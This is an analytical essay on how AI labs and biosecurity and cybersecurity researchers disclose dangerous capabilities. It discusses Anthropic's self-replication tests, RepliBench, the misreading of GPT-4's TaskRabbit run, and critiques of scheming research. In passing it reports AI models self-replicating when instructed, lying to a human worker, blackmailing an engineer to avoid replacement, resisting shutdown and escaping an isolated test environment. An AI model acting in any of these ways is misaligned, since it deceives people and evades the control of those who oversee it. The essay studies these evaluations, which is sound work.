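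Two newspapers ran Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) with different summary lines. The Express Tribune in Pakistan said that small models "could replicate, but struggled to complete the entire process". This line contradicts itself, because a model that can't complete the process can't replicate. The Deccan Chronicle in India ran a correct line that was only six words longer. It explained that the tests were simplified, that some security steps had been removed, and that the models that succeeded were GLM-5.2 and stronger ones.

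Longer articles did better. Ars Technica's report, *Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026), noted that the experiment revealed significant challenges, so the finding was "necessarily tempered". Nolan, writing in Fortune, explained early on that small models could not yet do the whole job, and gave critics their own section. But Fortune also reported that Anthropic "expects this gap to close" by the end of the year, which turns a conditional estimate into a prediction. At the end of the month, Bonifacic's Engadget feature *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) presented the threat as less novel than it seemed.

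The sharpest critic was Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ. He argued that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. Anthropic's own software had started the AI programs, the researchers had told them to spread, and nobody had locked the machines. Nolan reports that Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and added that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections. The Register's headline described Anthropic as conjuring up another threat that doesn't exist yet "to stoke fears of AI apocalypse".

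Kurtzer is right about the headline and about the hacking. The experiment had no security for a model to break through, so it can't show whether a model could do so. The complaint about agency is weaker, because testers are supposed to tell the model what to do in a capability test. Anthropic was testing whether a model could spread if somebody wanted it to, and the answer matters even if no model ever tries to on its own. The phrase "engineered to succeed" is also only partly fair. Most of the models, including all the small ones, failed under the same easy conditions, so the test does measure something.

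The Register is right that the threat doesn't exist yet, and Anthropic had said so first. They disagree about whether it is worth warning people a few months early. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI, thought it was, and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. A lab can wait for firmer evidence of most dangers, but not those of an open-weight model, because it can't withdraw the model after people have downloaded it.

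The models named in the post were all open-weight models that other companies had already released. A reader who saw only "Anthropic warns" and "AI models" could think that Claude was about to copy itself onto their home appliances. A more suspicious reader could note that those companies compete with Anthropic, and that alarm about open-weight models benefits a company that doesn't release any. This repeats the old accusation of regulatory capture, which has no bearing on whether GLM-5.2 reached eight machines.

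### Five false inferences

People could misread these disclosures in several ways, mostly by leaving out a condition. The table lists five of these mistakes and what the tests do support.

| Inference | Example | What the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, so observed | AI is already spreading through household devices | Models did all or part of the job in a closed network |
| Able, so inclined | GLM-5.2 wants to spread | It can manage the spreading when told to |
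| Helped, so unaided | GPT-4 hired a person and beat a CAPTCHA | It hired a person with an account, a card and a human at the browser, and the CAPTCHA timed out |
| Once, so usually | AI lies when people ask whether it is a robot | GPT-4 did so in one published run |
| Not found, so impossible | GPT-4 couldn't replicate, so AI can't | An early version failed in preliminary tests in 2023 |

Readers who see a bare list of risk categories may assume that a lab has observed everything it tests for. Ruth, the invented reader who assumes that labs list a danger only when they have evidence of it, makes a mild form of this mistake. Publishing results should correct it, but the October headlines suggest that results can produce a new version, in which readers know that something happened but are mistaken about where.

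Confusing ability with inclination leads people to worry about the wrong thing. Someone who thinks GLM-5.2 wants to spread may relax on learning that researchers told it to, but criminals can give it the same instruction, and ordinary computer worms spread without any inclination of their own. For a model that anyone can download, the ability is most of the danger. Inclination matters more for a model that its developer keeps under its own control, because the worry there is that the model will act against the people who run it.

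Help from people can greatly raise a model's success rate on a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time. If a researcher helps whenever it fails, it will finish nearly every time. Without help, it will finish in about 35 per cent of attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The hint inserted in the TaskRabbit run was this kind of help, but the run still failed.

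The same arithmetic is a reason not to dismiss tests in which people help. If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time instead of 90, its chance of finishing alone rises from 35 per cent to 90. A modest improvement on each step can therefore make the model suddenly much better at the whole task. This might happen with Zhou and Freeman's small models, which could do many of the steps but had trouble completing them in sequence. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so the figures are only an illustration, but they make "months away" a more reasonable claim than it first sounds.

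A single example shows that something can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does. If a model tells a certain kind of lie in 1 per cent of runs and testers do 100 runs, they have a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and people will retell the run with the lie. Boing Boing's version begins "GPT-4 will go to TaskRabbit", which makes one event sound like regular behaviour. Results from a few trials have a milder form of the same problem. Four successes in five trials is 80 per cent, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

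The last mistake, treating a result for one model as evidence about AI in general, gets worse with time. OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating is still a fair account of the early version it tested, but as evidence about AI in general, it went out of date with the next few generations of models. Readers rarely see a null result withdrawn or marked as old, so someone who learned in 2023 that AI couldn't copy itself may still believe it.

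Sceptics make similar errors. Some conclude that a test is worthless because it was simplified, or that a model lacks an ability because it was told to use it. Others conclude that a company's report is false because of the company's motive. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an article from May 2026, describes several experiments in which models got around restrictions or resisted shutdown, then calls Anthropic's handling of its model Claude Mythos "fearmongering-as-hype". The same passage reports that a preview version had escaped its isolated environment during tests. The escape is more important than the accusation of hype, but a reader who remembers only the word "hype" will miss it.

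### The chimpanzee comparison

Researchers can draw these mistaken inferences too. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued this in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI systems scheme, that is, secretly pursue goals their developers don't share. They compared this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language.

In one of the ape researchers' many anecdotes, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Admirers concluded that she had invented a name for the swan, but she may have been signing first about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim, to settle the matter. When he studied the film, he found that much of Nim's signing followed prompts that the teachers hadn't noticed they were giving.

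Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in work on scheming, which they thought relied too much on anecdote, lacked a clear theory of what it was looking for and often had no proper control conditions. They also objected to describing a model's output in terms of human wishes and intentions that the evidence didn't establish. They wanted the research to continue, but with more rigor.

The TaskRabbit story fits the criticism almost perfectly. It is one run, chosen because it was striking. A person supplied a crucial step, and the public credited it to the model. Unlike Nim's teachers, however, the researcher knew about the prompt, and the evaluators later published it in red type.

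The blackmail test holds up better, partly because Anthropic followed it up. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues ran similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies. They also ran the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models almost never misbehaved. So those pressures caused the blackmail, which was not limited to one model and would not have resulted from the emails alone.

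It doesn't settle why the pressures had that effect. A model might be protecting itself, or completing a story in which an affair, a deadline and a single way out all point towards blackmail. Lynch, Wright and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test. This counts against the idea that the model was merely playing along with an obvious game. But the runs were grouped by what Claude wrote, so whatever made it think of tests in some runs may also have made it behave better.

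Defenders of these tests can also point to their purpose. A claim that apes have language needs evidence about what apes generally do, whereas a safety test may only need to show that something can happen. An engineer who sees one bridge collapse doesn't wait for an average before worrying about the design. The comparison with the 1970s also fails in one important respect, because AI models, unlike Nim, are replaced by more capable ones every few months and may be given access to a company's email.

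Both sides can be right, since they use the same evidence for different purposes. One alarming run is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence for a general claim about what AI models will do. The argument also applies less to self-replication than to scheming, because a researcher can check whether a working copy exists on another machine, while whether a model "wanted" to deceive a worker depends on what wanting means.

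### What models can do now

In the three years after the first GPT-4 tests, the best models went from failing at self-replication to managing it in easy conditions. One of the more careful measurements is RepliBench (2025), a set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues also work. It divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the file of parameters that a copy needs), setting up the copy on another computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. None of the five leading models tested on its 86 tasks posed a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly.

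Resource acquisition was one of the obstacles. The models could rent computers from a cloud provider, but they had trouble with the identity checks that many businesses run on new customers. GPT-4 had not faced that problem in 2023 because the evaluators gave it a payment card. The model spent less than $30 of their money and did not earn any.

By May 2026, according to the website Live in the Future, an Anthropic model had copied itself in 81 per cent of attempts in an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI. The conditions favoured the model. The target machines had hardware good enough to run a copy and flawed software that a competent administrator would have fixed. The researchers told the model to replicate, and nobody reviewed its commands. But the model had to exploit a flaw in these machines, unlike those in Anthropic's October test, so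 Kurtzer's objection about unlocked doors doesn't apply to them.

Live in the Future also points out that Anthropic had removed self-replication from its thresholds three months before the result. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic was still studying the danger, as the October post shows. Somebody who followed only the thresholds would have seen self-replication dropped shortly before the ability appeared.

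The October experiment raises the possibility that a copy could run without a data centre. A model that could run on other people's television boxes wouldn't have to rent computers, so it would avoid the identity checks and card payments that slow renting down. A poor score on obtaining resources is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025, though it would still be somewhat reassuring for the largest models, which can't run on cheap devices.

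Zhou and Freeman expect such a program to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days. At one doubling every three days, a single infected device would become about a million in two months if nothing stopped it. In practice, the spread would probably slow as insecure devices ran out, owners unplugged them and defenders repaired the flaws. But while an ordinary worm can only use the flaws its author knew about, Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI worm could work out unfamiliar devices on its own.

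Neither Palisade's result nor Anthropic's shows a model copying itself without an instruction, getting past good defences or staying hidden for long. These gaps are large, and they are good reasons not to expect an imminent AI takeover. The worry is still reasonable, because the evidence supports the view that a capable model, told to spread among badly protected machines with adequate hardware, would probably succeed. That evidence goes beyond the CAPTCHA story of three years ago.

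## Deciding how much detail to give: the practice in biosecurity

Some readers may understand a lab's list correctly and want to use it to hurt people. Biologists have argued about this problem for 25 years, usually when a paper was already finished and a journal needed a decision on whether to publish it.

### Kinds of information hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes six ways that spreading true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. The examples in the last column apply these to AI labs.

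| Kind | What does the harm | Example from an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific data, such as a blueprint | The questions and model answers in a weapons test |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The first report that a model can do something nobody had thought of trying |
| Attention hazard | Pointing to something already public | Singling out a few dangers from thousands |
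| Template hazard | An example that others copy | A working set-up for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model |
| Signaling hazard | What the disclosure reveals about the discloser | A new category that readers take as a confession |
| Evocation hazard | The way of telling it | A test result written up as a thriller |

The attention hazard matters most for a bare list of categories. An attacker has to search countless ways to do harm for an effective one, and experts who announce what frightens them shorten the search. Bostrom points out that the better defenders become at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy, and a lab's test categories are meant to cover the worst weaknesses.

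Naming a risk helps only those attackers who had not already thought of it. An international treaty has banned biological weapons since the 1970s, so naming them in a safety framework will give hardly anyone a new idea. A subheading that named a neglected way of making them might give some attackers one.

Saying nothing can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Bostrom's typology can help a lab look for such hazards, but he does not try to estimate how common or serious any of them are.

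### The al-Qaeda memo

One famous piece of evidence that an attention hazard has drawn in a real attacker comes from two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul in 2001. According to the seller, they came from the office of al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. They contained a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes al-Zawahiri as writing that his side had noticed such weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make.

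The memo is probably genuine. A US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer (Taipei Times, 2002), and Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* describes the memo as "apparently written by" al-Zawahiri. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that the enemy it mentions may have been William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in 1997 and described what the same amount of anthrax could do to Washington.

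It is less clear whether al-Zawahiri was right about the group's history. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Western warnings may have been one influence among several. The memo also can't show how often a warning inspires an attacker, because nobody has collected memos from people who heard the same warnings and did nothing.

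Al-Qaeda's interest did not produce a weapon either. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to get what he needed, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor was working in a laboratory in Kandahar when the US-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Pita and Gunaratna stress that such a project takes many kinds of expertise, and note that Aum Shinrikyo also failed with anthrax, despite having plenty of money and equipment.

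A single memo shows that public concern can help to start a weapons programme, but it is a poor reason for never naming a danger, because the publicity gave al-Qaeda an aim without the means to achieve it. Al-Zawahiri mentioned people saying that the weapons were simple to make, which would encourage an attacker much more than hearing that they are dangerous. A lab doesn't suggest that anything is easy by listing help with biological weapons among the risks it tests for, but it would by publishing a result such as "Our model lets a beginner do an expert's work."

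### Four decisions about publication

In 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Australian researchers who had accidentally made mousepox, a mouse virus, much deadlier while trying to develop a contraceptive for pest mice. Because mousepox is related to smallpox, the result raised concerns about human disease. The researchers published it in full and said they wanted to warn people. Journals had no agreed procedure for such a paper. Two years later a group of leading editors agreed that they would occasionally have to change or refuse a paper whose likely harm outweighed its benefits. The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

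In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions of two papers on H5N1 bird flu but leave out the methods and any details that would let someone repeat the work. The two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each made a version of the virus that could pass between mammals. Scientists and health officials who needed the full papers were to get them privately. The board could only advise. The researchers also agreed to pause their experiments, and according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they did not resume until January 2013.

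In March 2012 the board examined revised versions and reversed its position, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority now thought that the details would not be immediately useful to an attacker and could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The plan to share the details privately had also run into legal obstacles, so the remaining choices were to publish everything or almost nothing. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods.

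The attempt to withhold the details made the two papers far more famous. It also came very late, after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. Publishing the conclusions without the methods was a sensible compromise in principle, but it needed a trusted way to share the methods, and nobody had set one up.

A compromise of that kind would have helped little in the next case. By 2017 a team at the University of Alberta had rebuilt horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, as part of work on a vaccine. Critics feared that this would show others that they could rebuild smallpox too. In Bostrom's terms this was an idea hazard, because the fact of success was itself sensitive, and news of it was out months before the paper. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after its own committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

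Two other journals had turned the paper down, whatever their reasons. That shows how weak a safeguard any one editor is, since the least worried editor can publish what the others refuse. If five journals each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing a paper, and decided independently, there would still be a 67 per cent chance that at least one would accept it (1 − 0.8⁵).

In the fourth case, the scientists spoke up before the danger existed. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. They feared that such bacteria could spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards making mirror bacteria, but nobody could do it yet, and the group thought it would take at least another decade.

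The warning gave the idea to anyone who might want to misuse it. But making a mirror organism would take years of expensive research, so those who most needed to hear it were the scientists who might do that research and the agencies that might pay for it. If the 38 scientists had kept quiet, well-meaning colleagues would have carried on. Nineteen months later, the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Some scientists still disagree about a ban at this stage, according to *Why the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, and no government had yet banned the work by law.

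All four groups eventually published. No publicly known attack has used the mousepox, bird flu or horsepox papers, but this is only mildly reassuring. Very few people have both the desire and the skill to carry out such an attack, so a paper could raise the risk considerably even if no one has used it yet.

### Current US policy

American policy now tries to settle the matter before anyone does the experiment. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaced rules from 2024. It bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could have serious consequences for society. The seven include making an agent easier to spread and recreating an extinct one, and a footnote adds mirror organisms. An independent body must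 review borderline projects, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, announced the policy in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), where its director called it the first explicit prohibition of such work.

The policy is much less strict about publication. Editors who receive a worrying manuscript "could consider" a stricter review than usual, and a project's safety plan may require its researchers to alert a journal before they submit a paper. But the harms that can count against a project include information hazards, so the government may refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what people would learn from it. A journal can still publish the results if someone else funds the experiment.

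The policy is less strict about AI. The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves foreign organisations or people on a government list. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor how AI and biology are combined. The policy does not tell AI labs what to publish about their tests.

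The main complaint about the policy is that its categories are too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broadly defined research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought that agencies could apply the policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Huxiu reports that the government had already paused 40 projects in 2025 under an earlier order, and that they were to stay paused. About half were related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance on what the new categories mean in practice.

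A broad category does less harm in a lab's list of tests, where the name may have no consequences, than when a release depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold for that category.

Lipsitch had a different objection to the 2024 rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave them an A minus but was disappointed that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky research. The new review body has to report publicly every year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security. Much like an AI lab, it will have to convince outsiders that it examined a danger carefully without showing them everything it saw.

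### What STREAM asks AI labs to publish

The most detailed attempt to solve that problem for AI is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a voluntary standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and has 28 criteria in six groups.

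For each test, a lab should say which ability it measures and what kind of attacker the lab has in mind. It should give the number of questions and a sample question with an answer, and say who or what marked the answers. It should also say which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were switched on and how the testers got the model to do its best. The scores should come with their margins of error and a comparison, preferably with human experts. The lab should also say what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether there was notable disagreement about what the results meant.

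A lab can leave out anything it believes would be dangerous to publish. It loses no marks if it says that it gave the missing details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and the party vouches for them. McCaslin and colleagues expect a lab to withhold detailed information about acquiring weapons, critical steps in an attack, and particular pathogens where the facts are not widely known. The same exception covers ways of defeating a model's safeguards.

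Their sample question is redacted to hide the pathogen, the purpose of the task and every step of the answer. A reader can still see that the model had to write a long, detailed laboratory plan, roughly how long the hidden parts are, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

STREAM measures only how well a lab reports its tests, so a lab could receive a full score for perfectly describing a bad test of a dangerous model.

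### How three system cards compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one card, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any card. The reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. For its best-reported test, o3's card at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Claude's 11 of 23 and Gemini's 5 of 19.

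None of the cards gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the results that would have overturned the lab's conclusion. Safety may explain the first two omissions, although a lab can redact part of a question and show the rest to an institute. Safety hardly explains the third, because an attacker gains little from knowing what score would have worried the lab.

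Some of the other omissions were harmless to fill and changed what the results seemed to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its card showed steady improvement and nothing more. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one test the experts had answered a harder version, which flatters the model.)

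In o3's case, the missing detail was about the test's format. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. The test's designers later ran the version they recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. A reader of the system card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI could have explained the difference between the formats without revealing anything about viruses.

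The comparison has limits, because the people who made it also helped to write the standard, and the three cards they looked at came out before the standard existed. They did let the companies comment on draft assessments, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, fits that impression. It names each biological test and states that the testers ran every automated benchmark three times, used each model's highest reasoning setting and allowed up to 65,536 tokens for each answer. It also compares Beam, the new model, with 12 open models. Biologists ask how much a risky paper would add to what people can already get, and this comparison helps to answer the same question about Beam.

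### What carries over to AI

The biosecurity practice of naming a class of risk but withholding the method also suits AI labs. In its policy, the US government publicly lists the seven kinds of result it fears without explaining how to achieve any of them. An AI lab can likewise say that it tests for "help with biological weapons", but it should share the test questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that got past its safeguards only with an institute that can check them.

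AI labs are better placed than the bird flu researchers were in 2012, because several labs already share details of their tests with government institutes, while the private channel that the advisory board wanted did not exist. But labs also have more reason to be secretive than Fouchier and Kawaoka, who, like most scientists, needed to publish their methods to advance their careers. A lab may want to hide a method from its rivals or a weak test from its critics, and it can excuse either by saying that the details are too dangerous to publish. Bostrom treats the loss of intellectual property as a separate hazard from helping an enemy. When a lab withholds something, it should say which of the two it is worried about.

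The timing of the mirror-life warning is harder to copy. Those scientists had at least ten years of lead time, and the dangerous work depended on grants that governments could refuse. Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who wrote about small models copying themselves, estimated that the danger was months away, and the models came from other companies that didn't need grants. A short lead time is a reason to name a category earlier, before there is a model with the ability that people could seek out.

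Once a model can give expert help with weapons, saying so publicly can be riskier than naming a result in biology. Al-Zawahiri told Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way forward, and al-Qaeda never found a good enough one. Someone who reads that a particular model has this ability may be able to open it in a browser. A lab that runs the model on its own computers can deal with this by strengthening the safeguards before publishing, much as in coordinated disclosure for software. A virologist can't do this, because nobody can add a safeguard to a paper already in print.

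An open-weight model is more like the paper. When Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2 could manage the spread of copies through a network, they pointed attackers to a model that its maker could no longer recall. They also told the owners and makers of cheap devices what to prepare for. Publishing was probably right, because anyone able to repeat the experiment could have learned this by trying a handful of well-known models, whereas the defenders had no reason to run it. The case for publishing would be weaker if the model were obscure, or if getting it to work had taken an unusual trick.

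Suppose Alder, the invented lab, finds that its model answers questions about laboratory work as well as a trained virologist. By these standards, it should publish the risk category, the kind of attacker it has in mind, the model's score beside the experts' score, and the score that would have stopped the release. It should black out most of the sample question and give the blacked-out text to an institute. If the result depended on a new way around the model's safeguards, Alder should close that gap before mentioning that it existed.

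## Deciding how much detail to give: the practice in cybersecurity

Biologists have mostly argued about publication one paper at a time. Security researchers find too many software flaws for that, so they follow standing rules with fixed deadlines. Those rules favour publication, and under most of them a flaw becomes public even if the company that made the software hasn't fixed it.

Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once, argue that attackers may already have found the flaw, so secrecy keeps only the victims ignorant. Companies also fix flaws faster when their customers can read about them. Critics object that other attackers have not found the flaw, and publication reveals it to them while every user is still exposed.

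Telling the software's maker privately and waiting as long as it takes can leave flaws unfixed. Researchers at Google worked that way for over a decade before Google set up Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and that some flaws were never fixed.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the software's maker hears about a flaw before the public does. A deadline stops the maker from delaying publication indefinitely. In October 2000, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports from finders to makers, announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks (CERT/CC, 2000). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology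 that waiting 45 days helped the "bad guys", who didn't need that long, but he also thought CERT/CC would face criticism whatever it did.

### Deadlines in practice

Someone who wants CERT/CC's help with a flaw sends it a report. CERT/CC tries to verify the flaw, decides whether to take the case and contacts the maker. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, it plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker.

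Project Zero finds flaws itself and deals with makers directly. From 2021 until November 2026, it gave a maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then gave users 30 days to install the fix before publishing the details. A flaw fixed on day 40, for example, was published on day 70. A maker that was going to miss day 90 could get up to 14 more days by committing to a date, and Project Zero then published by day 120 at the latest. If the flaw was still not fixed on day 90 and the maker had no extension, Project Zero published that day. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had only seven days to fix it.

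Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015 and July 2025. Makers fixed 85 per cent of them within the 90-day deadline and another 12 per cent in the extra 14 days. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a fix. It also reports that one company began responding 40 per cent faster and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. There was no comparison group, so the deadlines may not fully explain these results.

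Project Zero defended publishing 60 unfixed flaws by arguing that a single flaw is seldom enough for an attack. An attacker usually has to combine several and make them work reliably, and anyone with the skill to do that could find other flaws anyway.

That defence is weaker now that AI models can supply some of the skill, but Project Zero has responded by shortening its deadlines. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the 30 days of secrecy after a fix no longer protect anyone. Since 13 November 2026, Project Zero has published details 90 days after the report, whatever the maker has done. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar cut three days after Project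 Zero's change. From January 2027 the company will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance each week of independently finding a particular flaw. Over 90 days, the risk is about 12 per cent. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5 per cent, the 90-day risk is 48 per cent, and a 30-day deadline would cut it to 20 per cent. But the shorter deadline only helps if the maker can produce a fix in 30 days. Companies told Project Zero that a harsh deadline might make them fix the flaws it reported ahead of worse ones, or give up on meeting deadlines at all, so it is making the change gradually.

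### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial that is the closest parallel to naming a test category without giving details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw or its severity. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Willis wanted to warn companies that build on other companies' software, such as a phone maker that uses somebody else's graphics chip, because they often take a long time to pass a fix on to their own customers.

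The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, welcomed the pressure on makers but worried that an alert with no severity rating could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader, Ian McKellar, replied that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products.

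In an online discussion of *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), the commenter woodruffw raised another objection. A small open-source project might make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could relate to security, and anyone can see them. An attacker who knows that a fix is coming can probably pick it out and start building an attack before users have installed it. The size of this attention hazard depends on how far the alert narrows the search. An attacker learns almost nothing from "a flaw in Windows" but may learn enough from "a flaw in this small library." The word "cyberattacks" in a lab's framework is closer to the Windows example.

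The results so far don't show whether the trial got fixes to users sooner, as Willis wanted. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 flaws from that year that makers had fixed or otherwise closed, all but three of them within 90 days. But for 46 of the 57, the date when the first user was protected was listed as "Unknown".

Project Zero publishes one of these alerts only after it has found a flaw, so readers are right to infer that there is evidence of one, whereas a lab may list a category out of routine. Each alert also gives a date by which the details will follow, which labs' lists rarely do.

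### Why more published flaws can mean a safer product

The tracker is also easy to misread as showing that Apple's software is far less safe than Google's. Of the 44 flaws still within their deadlines, 33 were in Apple's products and only three in Google's. Project Zero had reported all 33 since late August, and 30 of them were in software that handles images, so the number mainly reflects where the team had been looking. None of Apple's flaws was overdue, while six other flaws were, five of them in Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

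The number of published flaws in a product depends on how many flaws it has and on how hard people have searched for them. Suppose researchers examine one product, Harbour, thoroughly and another, Meadow, hardly at all, and the makers fix every flaw the researchers find.

| | Harbour | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws at the start | 100 | 200 |
| Share that researchers find | 40% | 5% |
| Flaws published and fixed | 40 | 10 |
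| Flaws left for attackers | 60 | 190 |

Harbour has four times as many published flaws as Meadow but less than a third as many left. A buyer who compares only the published figures will wrongly choose Meadow.

AI has made these counts even harder to interpret. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the number of serious flaws published by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The number rose because the organisations had a new AI model and a lot of money to spend on searching, not because their software had become that much worse.

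There is little evidence of how investors respond, and it concerns news about an AI model rather than counts of flaws. On 27 March 2026, after news leaked of a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, shares in five American security companies fell 5 to 8 per cent, according to ShareCompare (2026). Digital Today reported that investors feared AI companies would take the security companies' customers. A month later Ramaswamy, in *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets*, recommended buying the same kind of shares, citing a series of hacks and Anthropic's announcement of the model. A model's dangerous ability can be a reason to sell security shares or to buy them, so share prices are a poor guide to how worried people are.

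### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced that model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release it to the public. In effect, it applied coordinated disclosure to a whole model by giving access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their products before attackers had a model as good.

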